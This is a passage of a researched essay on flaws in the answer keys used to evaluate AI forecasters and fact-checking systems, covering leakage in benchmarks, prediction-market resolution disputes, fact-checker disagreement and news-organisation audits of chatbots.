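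*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection, that news mostly covers things that happened. A newspaper will report that schools in Nevada closed this week, but not that schools in Washington stayed open. Questions written from articles therefore tend to describe real events in unusual detail. One Daily Oracle question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model can guess "Yes" without knowing anything about Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions are this specific, though they call the judgement subjective.

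Adding a "No" question for each article helps only partly, because those questions can contain hints too. One asks whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen", which suggests that it was Cohen.

To measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on some of the questions and tested it on later ones. It had no access to news articles or to the later questions' outcomes. They report that such weak classifiers exceed 80% accuracy on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In their appendix, they instead give "up to 80%" for the four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. When they rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-option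 questions right. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right.

A high score on Daily Oracle is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast. The benchmark's main finding is more reliable. Dai and colleagues found that performance on yes-or-no questions fell by about 22% between January 2020 and December 2024, as the models' training data got older. The hints cannot explain this fall if they were equally easy to use in every year. Comparisons between models are less reliable, since some models may be better than others at using the hints.

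Bosse and colleagues avoided the problem by writing their questions before the events. They also started mostly from news, with 2,000 recent articles among their 2,500 starting texts. The rest were forecasts of company revenue. But AI agents used these texts only as inspiration for questions about the following three months. The agents drafted 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025, and other agents kept 1,499 that seemed clear, difficult and possible to settle.

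These questions have patterns too. When a large institution had announced a plan, it almost never carried it out within three months, and about 71% of all the answers were "No". Knowing that institutions are slow will help a forecaster do well, but that is real knowledge about the world. A forecaster who gave a probability of 29% for every question would have a Brier score of about 0.21. All the models that Bosse and colleagues tested did better than that, so they must have done more than rely on the overall share of "No" answers.

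### Clues in dates

Researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved, because waiting for new events takes months. This method, called backtesting, can reveal answers even if people wrote the questions in advance. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on a resolved question can infer that the answer is "No", since "Yes" could not have been confirmed yet.

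Logical leakage occurs when only some of a question's possible answers could have been confirmed by the time of the test, so the fact that the question has been settled helps give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues found it in at least 3.8% of one dataset taken from forecasting platforms and at least 10% of another. Evaluators can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by then.

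Date leakage occurs when the articles a model reads in a backtest reveal information from after the forecast date. Search engines' date filters don't reliably prevent this, because websites update old pages without changing the date and show current headlines in sidebars. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even correctly dated results can contain clues. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics, probably because the search engine had since learned to connect that date with the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

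Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *LEAF*, a benchmark in which a search agent collects news for each forecast. Two other agents, running on different companies' models, check whether each item is true and when it was published, and the system keeps the item only if they agree. Specialists in fields such as finance and weather audited 500 cases and found information from after the forecast date in 43 (8.6%) without the checks and 8 (1.6%) with them. Five of those 8 were off by a single day, which matters little for a forecast three or seven days ahead.

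The checks are clearly worth having, but they raised the share of correct publication dates only from 61% to 81%, and some leakage remains. If a forecast draws on 20 news items and each has an independent 1.6% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.984²⁰, or about 28%. At 8.6% per item, it would be 83%.

A partial leak can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that moves a forecast a share *w* of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − *w*) times as large. Because the Brier score squares it, the leak removes this share of the honest score:

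$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

Suppose a model without leaked information would have given a robot injury a 40% chance, and the injury happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a misdated article moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer.

Zhang and Stadie also show that a common test for leakage is unreliable. Researchers compare a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, and suspect leakage if it did better on the older ones. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five models, using only questions resolved after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because models know more about the world close to their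 cutoff. Distinguishing this legitimate advantage from leakage requires outside information, such as the scores of a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

### Settling questions with AI agents

Bosse and colleagues settled their questions with three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, one of which had a different prompt. If the three did not all agree, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer. This happened for 131 of the 1,499 questions. When two of the Gemini agents had agreed, the Claude agent chose their answer 74% of the time.

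The expert checked 100 questions by hand and found four errors. Two questions had the wrong outcome, one marked "Yes" and one marked "No". The other two should have been annulled, or thrown out, because no valid answer was available. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Annulment was the system's clearest weakness. The expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions, but the system annulled only one of those. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, but the system annulled only five. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tended to rely on the snippets on a search results page without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

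Adding more copies of the same agent will not correct an error that they all tend to make. When the three Gemini agents agreed on a wrong answer, the question did not go to the tiebreaker. Giving one agent a different prompt made the agents somewhat more independent. The two with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each of them disagreed with the third on about 100.

Questions are hardest to settle when the answer depends on something not happening. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so the absence of news is good evidence that it did not happen. The absence of news is much weaker evidence for obscure events. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news of such additions, while the answer was in a database that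 they would have had to search. An injury never reported to a journalist, such as a woman's broken wrist, would cause the same error, because an agent would find no article and answer "No".

A better model can avoid some of these mistakes. Asked whether a US transport grant page had listed new awards during a certain period, Gemini looked at the current page and its "last updated" date. Opus either recognised that this could not answer the question or looked up archived copies from the right dates. Newer models are now available, so the 4.9% probably overstates the error rate of a resolver built today, but only a new manual check could confirm that.

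### Which benchmarks depend on prediction markets

Many benchmarks rely on outside sources to settle their questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) started with a bank of 6,435 questions. About a third (2,060) came from four forecasting platforms: Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and a small one called RFI. The other 4,375 asked about figures in public datasets, such as share prices, French temperatures or the number of protests in Niger. Almost three-quarters of these used ACLED, a record of political violence and protest that draws heavily on news reports.

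ForecastBench uses only questions about the future, which rules out the leaks that affect backtests. It scores a dataset question against the latest available figure, so a later revision can change the answer. For questions from the platforms, it uses each platform's own resolution. Until a question resolves, it scores forecasts against the previous day's crowd forecast. If the crowd puts the chance of a robot injury at 70%, a model that forecasts 60% gets a score of 0.01 before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could do very well on unresolved questions by looking up and copying the crowd's forecast.

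Several newer benchmarks use Polymarket. LEAF takes the questions and outcomes for its event forecasts from there. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces Polymarket-Sim, which each day selects 30 Polymarket events due to resolve the next day. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) combines 254 questions written by AI agents with 33 from Polymarket. KalshiBench takes its questions from Kalshi, another large prediction market, according to *TimeSeek* (2026).

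| Benchmark | Where the questions come from | What settles them |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle | News articles, after the event | The same article |
| Bosse and colleagues | Mostly news articles, before the event | AI agents searching the web |
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | Templates filled in from public datasets | The latest figure in the dataset |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Four forecasting platforms | The platform's resolution, or the crowd forecast until then |
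| LEAF, event questions | Polymarket | Polymarket's outcome |
| Polymarket-Sim | Polymarket | Polymarket's outcome |
| *Yesterday's Tomorrows*, market questions | Polymarket | Polymarket's outcome |

Prediction markets are attractive partly because researchers do not have to judge the answers themselves. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tests groups of AI agents on Polymarket questions, calls the outcome a "ground-truth resolution" that is "independent of any judge, curator, or evaluator". The outcome is independent of the researchers, but people still decide it, as several well-known disputes show. None of the benchmarks above is known to have used the disputed markets described below.

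### Zelenskyy's suit

In 2025 Polymarket users bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would be photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The rules left the decision to a "consensus of credible reporting", according to Omelchenko's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*.

On 24 June Zelenskyy went to a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that seemed to be made of the same cloth, though Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025) describes the cut as less traditional than a classic suit. Everyone could see what he was wearing, so the dispute was only about whether to call it a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people would not think of it as a suit.

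Several major news outlets called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit, Omelchenko reports. Even a community-run Polymarket account posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night", according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

The official answer was "No". The disputes went to a vote of people who hold UMA tokens, weighted by how many tokens each person has staked. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that "Yes" got 7%, 6% and 5% in three votes on the suit. The market closed on 8 July after bets totalling $242 million.

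Some losing bettors alleged that large token holders had rigged the result. A co-founder of UMA denied this, and The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* found no proof of it. But the article noted that the ten biggest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of those used in an average vote, and that all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, far less than the amount bet.

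Voters may also have had an innocent reason for this decision, since UMA voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. DL News explains that voters who end up in the minority are penalized. The safest choice is therefore to vote as they expect others to, and an earlier ruling is a good guide to that. A forecaster would have predicted this label better from UMA's past decisions than from newspaper reports.

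### An edited war map

Another market asked whether Russia would capture a certain road junction in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the end of 15 November 2025. Its rules, as shown on the trading-data site Struct, relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. "Yes" would win if any part of the junction was shaded red on that map. A second map would be used if ISW's was unavailable, and credible news reports would be used only if both maps were permanently unavailable.

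Someone at ISW edited the map to show a Russian advance, although there was no sign that Russian troops had reached the junction and Ukraine was still fighting for the town days later. Polymarket paid out on "Yes", and the advance was gone from the map by the next morning. Some winners made as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. That return implies that they bought at about 0.3 cents on the dollar, when the market price put the chance of a capture at about 0.3%. An AI system that gave the same forecast would have been right about the war but received nearly the worst possible Brier score.

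The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) calls the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" but does not say who made it or why. Accounts differ on when the edit was made. ISW dates it to the night of 15 to 16 November, US Eastern time, whereas 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed the capture by 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning on the US East Coast.

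The market's rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", which arguably made "No" the correct ruling as well as the true answer. But traders could not be sure the red shading was an error until ISW removed it. A rule requiring several independent reports would probably have given the right answer, since no other source seems to have confirmed the advance. ISW has since added a note to the map showing whether the day's changes are final, so anyone writing a similar question could specify the final version. ISW objects to any use of its maps for betting.

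### Threats over a missile report

On 10 March 2026, during the war between Iran and Israel, a missile hit a wooded area about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported in a short post that it had struck open ground and hurt nobody. More than $14 million in bets on a prediction market depended on whether Iran struck Israel that day. Under the market's rules, an intercepted missile did not count as a strike, even if its debris landed in Israel and caused damage.

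Over the next few days, people who had bet on "No" pressed Fabian to write that only fragments had fallen. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes the campaign, which began with polite emails asking for a correction. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot of Fabian agreeing to one. A journalist at another outlet passed on a request from an acquaintance, who turned out to have bet on the outcome and had offered the journalist a share of the winnings. Finally, a man who said Fabian was costing him and others $900,000 sent death threats that mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings. The Washington Post reviewed one of the messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

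Fabian did not change the report, and the evidence supports it. He cites information from the Israeli military and a video of an explosion far too large for a falling fragment. In mid-March the tracking site Polyguana still listed the market as disputed. "Yes" was trading at 99.75%, so traders expected the market to resolve that way. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

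The case shows that using news to settle questions can give people a reason to change the news. Suppose a bettor stands to lose $900,000 and believes that a $50,000 bribe would raise the chance of a favourable correction from 1% to 10%. The bribe would be worth 9% of $900,000, or $81,000, which is more than it costs. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept such an offer. Journalists could also bet on what they are about to publish.

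Requiring a consensus makes this harder, because a bettor would have to influence several newsrooms. It helps least with minor events that one reporter covers and others repeat. The sender of one of the emails complained that an Indian business site was already quoting Fabian's report. A false correction might have spread the same way and misled people who had never heard of the bet, including anyone using the article to label a forecasting question or compile a database of attacks.

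### One event, two answers

Polymarket and Kalshi both had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared on stage and danced, but it was unclear whether she was singing. Polymarket settled on "Yes" after a dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi found the case too ambiguous and paid everyone at the last price before it paused trading, which was 26 cents for "Yes" and 74 cents for "No". A benchmark using Polymarket would have recorded that she performed, while one using Kalshi would have had no usable answer.

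Platforms can also disagree when the facts are clear. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, died in an airstrike at the end of February 2026. Polymarket's market on whether he would be out of power resolved to "Yes", according to Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*. Kalshi's rules made an exception for death, so it paid out at an earlier price instead.

InGame reports that Kalshi first said it would use the last price before "confirmed reporting of death". Rumours had already pushed the price up by then, so this would still have rewarded people for betting on the death. Kalshi later changed the cutoff to the death itself. Using the event rather than the first report of it as the cutoff made a large difference to the payout.

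Even everyday questions can differ in ways their titles don't show. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) compares two markets on the day's highest temperature in New York. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often records a different figure. Researchers who combine questions from several platforms need to compare the full rules, even when the answers happen to match.

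### How often resolutions are disputed

Defenders of these labels can argue that most questions are clear and that the well-known cases became famous because they are unusual. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found 2,358 disputed markets on Polymarket, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. Annulled questions are more common but still a small minority. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of theirs needed to be annulled.

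This is a good reply for large benchmarks. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the average Brier score can change by at most 0.01, which is less than the 0.015 gap between the two best models that Bosse and colleagues tested. A single error matters more in a small test. One wrong label among the 33 market questions in *Yesterday's Tomorrows* can change the average on those questions by up to 0.03.

The dispute rate differs from the error rate because traders sometimes dispute correct answers, and a wrong answer can go through if nobody objects in time. The dispute rate also covers many questions that are easy to settle. About half of the Polymarket questions in ForecastBench's bank were on sports, where the score is rarely in doubt. Disputes are probably more common for questions that depend on interpreting the news, such as whether a peace deal is "permanent", which UMA voters had to decide in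 June 2026. Benchmarks that favour heavily traded markets may also include more disputed questions, since traders have more reason to dispute an answer when more money is at stake.

Evaluators can remove some unclear questions in advance. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI systems that bet on Kalshi, dropped a market on which AI model would be "top-ranked" at the end of April 2026, because the rules did not name a ranking. If disputes arise later, evaluators could mark the affected questions and report each model's score with and without them.

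## Fact-checkers' verdicts as answer keys

Unlike the resolver of a forecasting question, who decides whether something happened, a fact-checker decides whether a statement is true. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes fact-checkers' articles as containing the claim, some background, a discussion of the evidence and a verdict. What a test of fact-checking software measures depends on its labels, which may record whether a claim is true, whether the given evidence supports it, or how a fact-checker rated it.

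Suppose the delivery robot company's spokesman says on 10 March that its robots have never injured anyone in the city.

- A robot broke a woman's wrist on 3 March, so the claim is false.
- One test gives the AI system a single document, a city safety report that lists no robot injuries. The report supports the claim, so the label is "supported".
- A fact-checker finds the local paper's article, but the company insists that the woman tripped. The fact-checker rates the claim "Half True", and a second test uses that as its label.

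An AI system that answers "false" is right about the world and gets no credit on either test.

### Where the labels come from

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, set the pattern for testing whether evidence supports a claim. People wrote claims from sentences in Wikipedia, often changing a fact, and labelled each one by whether Wikipedia supported it, refuted it or had too little information to do either. LIAR, a dataset from 2017, contains about 12,800 short statements from PolitiFact, labelled with PolitiFact's ratings. A system can do well on FEVER by comparing a claim with text from Wikipedia, but on LIAR it has to predict PolitiFact's ratings, and it may get some help from the speaker's name and party, which the data include.

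AVeriTeC (2023) uses real claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. Its annotators collected evidence from the web as questions and answers, then gave each claim one of four labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) lists these as Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence and Conflicting Evidence.

AVeriTeC is still in use. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests systems on the AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateFEVER and ClimateCheck datasets. AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck also had shared tasks in 2025, competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same claims.

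| Dataset | Where the claims come from | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Sentences written from Wikipedia | Whether Wikipedia supports the claim |
| SciFact | Scientific claims written by experts | Whether research abstracts support the claim |
| ClimateFEVER | Climate claims found online | Whether Wikipedia sentences support the claim |
| ClimateCheck | Climate claims on social media | Whether research papers support the claim |
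| AVeriTeC | Claims that fact-checkers had examined | Whether the collected web evidence supports the claim |
| LIAR | PolitiFact | PolitiFact's rating |

Other recent tests use larger or more varied sets of verdicts. Qazi, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organisations had assessed. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) introduces a set of 61,514 claims in several languages.

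PolitiFact remains a common source. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* evaluates 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact gave, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. A model that answers "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" is therefore marked wrong, although both ratings mean the claim is untrue. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) avoids this mismatch by merging the two ratings in its own set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims.

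### How often fact-checkers agree

If two fact-checkers often rate the same claim differently, a system that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only one in ten statements had been checked by both. The sample had 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 Post checks, with 77 statements in common, according to a hostile commentary, *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*.

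In a working version of the study, Cohen's kappa for the shared statements was 0.52, much lower than social scientists accept, according to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). In the published version, the two outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between.

A larger study came to a far more favourable conclusion. In *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report that software found 749 matching claims among 11,639 from Snopes and PolitiFact. The ratings conflicted for 228 of the 749, a raw agreement of about 70%. After reading the conflicting cases and setting aside minor differences in rating, the researchers found only one real conflict. According to *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023),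 it arose because PolitiFact took "anyone" in the claim to mean "any American".

Agreement on the same 749 claims is therefore 70% or nearly 100%, depending on whether "False" and "Mostly False" count as the same answer. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) similarly found that the Post and PolitiFact almost always agreed on whether a statement by Donald Trump was false, but only moderately on how deceptive it was. An evaluator who needs only "true" or "false" can rely on verdicts much more than one who scores all six steps of the rating scale.

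Fact-checkers disagree more about claims in the middle of the scale partly because ratings there can err in either direction. Suppose two fact-checkers each choose the most suitable rating 70% of the time, and otherwise choose one step too high or one step too low with equal probability. For a claim in the middle of the scale, they agree with probability 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%. For a claim at the bottom, there is no lower step, so each chooses the bottom rating 85% of the time and they agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, even though they are equally careful in both cases.

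Claims in the middle also require more judgement. If the spokesman says that injuries fell by half, and they fell from two to one while the company withdrew most of its robots, the claim is accurate but misleading. Two honest editors can rate it differently. Poynter (2017), discussing Lim's study, describes assigning a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method", and adds that editors' standards may shift over the years.

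### Which claims get checked

Fact-checkers choose claims that matter to their readers and seem doubtful. They have no reason to check a minister's statement that Paris is in France. This is sensible journalism, but it means that test sets built from their verdicts contain a far higher share of false claims than ordinary speech does.

A system might flag 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 20% of true ones. In a test set where 70% of the claims are false, about 91% of its flags would be correct. If someone then ran the same system on everything politicians say in a week, of which perhaps 5% is false, only about 19% of its flags would be correct. An evaluator who reported only the 91% figure would badly mislead a newsroom that wanted to use the system.

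Outlets also choose different claims to check, as the small overlap Lim found shows. A score on PolitiFact's claims applies to the kind of American political statement its editors pick, and may not carry over to medical rumours in Turkish. The supply of new verdicts is also at risk, as Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) reports continuing losses among fact-checking projects as funding tightens.

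### PolitiFact's withdrawn verdict

On 15 September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News that the coronavirus was "a man-made virus created in the lab". PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire" the next day. Funke (2020) wrote in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* that the virus's genetic structure "rules out" laboratory manipulation, citing an article in Nature Medicine and statements by health authorities.

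In May 2021 PolitiFact removed the fact-check from its database pending a fuller review, but kept the original text online under an editor's note. PolitiFact wrote in the note that some of its sources had asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this assertion was now "more widely disputed". It thus conceded that its verdict had been too certain, but still described Yan's claim that the virus was man-made as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

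The rating applied to Yan's claim that someone had made the virus, not to the theory that a natural virus escaped during research. Funke's article mentions such an escape as a possibility that the evidence did not exclude, but it also quotes officials who said that the virus did not come from a lab, so readers could easily have confused the two theories. The Washington Examiner's *PolitiFact retracts Wuhan lab theory ‘fact-check’* treats the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat by news organisations whose first assessments were premature. That is a fair criticism of the original certainty, but the withdrawal is not evidence for Yan's claim.

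The change matters for a test even if Yan was wrong. An AI system that called the claim unproven would have been marked wrong under the 2020 label but would have matched PolitiFact's 2021 position. The six-step scale has no rating for "in dispute", and a dataset built from PolitiFact's database after May 2021 would probably leave the claim out. If fact-checkers remove verdicts they no longer stand by, later datasets will make the fact-checkers look more reliable than they were. Labels with an "as known on" date would preserve both versions.

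### When a system finds the published verdict

A system with web search can look up a claim's fact-check and copy the verdict. Suppose it finds the verdict for 60% of the claims in a test and gets 70% of the others right by its own reasoning. It scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%, but it will be right only 70% of the time on new claims that no fact-checker has examined.

The evidence supplied with a test can also contain the answer. *Recon, Answer, Verify* acknowledges that some of the evidence in its PolitiFact data includes the fact-checker's own analysis, or even the label. AVeriTeC was designed to prevent such leaks by including only evidence from before each claim. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) checks how well this worked by recovering publication dates from the web pages. Of the 2,232 pieces of evidence with a reliable date, 419 (18.8%) were newer than the claim. The other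 3,333 had no reliable date, so the overall share could be higher or lower.

Evidence newer than a claim does not always reveal the verdict. If the hospital releases its injury figures a week after the spokesman's statement, a fact-checker should use them. *RAEGNet* (2026), which detects fake news from text and images, keeps such later facts. It removes fact-checking pages, copies of the original item and anything that states a verdict outright, then uses a language model to look for verdicts worded less directly. This filter is right for testing whether a system can reason from evidence. To test whether the system could have flagged a claim on the day it appeared, an evaluator must also remove the later facts.

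Filtering search results does not help if the fact-check was in the model's training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examines 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabricated stories. The models correctly rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the rest. This gap may partly exist because fact-checkers pick stories that are easier to disprove, but the models also seemed to echo the published fact-checks. Qazi and colleagues guard against fact-checks in the training data by including claims made after that data ended.

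Models can still give the wrong answer when a fact-checker has published a verdict. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context*, web search improved the models' scores only moderately even though PolitiFact's articles were online. The scores rose far more when the researchers supplied summaries of those articles. This result is very useful for designing an assistant but provides little evidence of whether the models can check a claim for themselves.

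When someone asks a chatbot about a rumour, the best thing it can do is find a good fact-check. Copying the fact-checker's verdict is a flaw only in a test meant to measure whether the chatbot can check claims itself.

### The EBU and BBC study of AI assistants

News organisations also grade chatbots directly. The best-known study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries each put the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came mainly from what people had typed into search engines and were not chosen to trip up the assistants. Every prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

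The 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These included links that did not support the text and answers with no links. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%.

The 45% includes answers with significant sourcing problems, so it is not the share of answers that were wrong. Gemini also raised the figure considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. All four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

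The study had no shared answer key. Journalists judged accuracy against the facts on the day of the answer, and sourcing by reading the pages that the assistant cited. The share of answers with a significant issue ran from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 120 answers each, chance alone would rarely move a broadcaster more than ten points from 45%. The assistants may work better in some languages, but the EBU acknowledges that journalists probably also applied the scale differently. Its published method does not have two journalists rate the same answer independently, which would have measured that difference. Project teams reviewed every significant issue that a journalist reported, which catches unfair complaints but not errors that the journalist missed.

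The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for readers, and the report calls for AI companies to be held to account. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four, but the journalists still knew they were grading AI. Including a few unlabelled answers written by people would have provided a baseline. Without one, the 45% figure can't show whether the assistants did worse than an ordinary search or a hurried reporter.

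The BBC had run an earlier round, and its own figure for significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The products may have improved more than this suggests, because the first round used some paid versions and the second used free ones. In July 2026 the EBU was still campaigning on AI and news, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, which was by then a year out of date. That figure describes systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind the models of late 2026.

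### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots only on claims it has already judged false. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten claims from the company's catalogue and write three prompts for each. One asks neutrally about the claim, one assumes it is true, and one is written as if by a user who wants to spread it. The analysts class each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful counts as misinformation.

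NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. Every response is classed as a repeated false claim, a debunk or a non-response, so the share of debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. The chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones because they had stopped declining to answer. Among the prompts they did answer, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, which is a real deterioration but much less than a doubling.

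NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% in January 2026, with 11 chatbots and new claims. Ten claims are too few to show whether the chatbots had improved or the claims were easier. Scores for single chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder gives error rates for August 2025 of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, a difference of two answers when each chatbot received 30 prompts.

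The sharpest published criticism concerns a March 2025 audit on stories spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that chatbots repeated the stories 33.55% of the time. Other researchers wrote their own prompts and got false claims in only 5% of answers, as they report in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. Only 8% of the answers mentioned Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them. They argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that chatbots cite such sites because reliable outlets have published little on a subject, not because Russia has manipulated the models.

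NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that real users ask leading questions and that some want propaganda. It adds that a later replication will give different results because chatbots start citing new debunks as they appear. Both points are reasonable, and they mean that NewsGuard's figure measures how chatbots handle hard prompts while a false story is fresh, rather than how often people get false answers. The critics' study was small, and its 5% depends just as much on the choice of prompts.

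The audits also include no true claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. In the EBU study, Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user was thinking of a film, although two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of about a week. NewsGuard's test would not detect that kind of mistake. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells similar testing to AI companies and advertises it in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*.

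A joint experiment with the US broadcaster NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), addresses some of these problems. Researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and put the questions to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks, so the answer key still came from one company, and the stories were still all false. But the researchers also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, and the chatbots left the false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

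For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them, including simple factual questions. No chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive topics, but several gave outdated figures or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. Full Fact wrote the benchmark answers itself and published them, so critics can dispute each one.

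### Are the verdicts partisan?

Some critics consider the whole set of verdicts political. The hostile commentary on Lim's study argues that outlets that disagree so often must be incompetent, and objects to their choice of claims as well as their standards of truth. If fact-checkers do favour one side, a system trained on their verdicts will learn to favour it too, and tests that use those verdicts will reward it for doing so.

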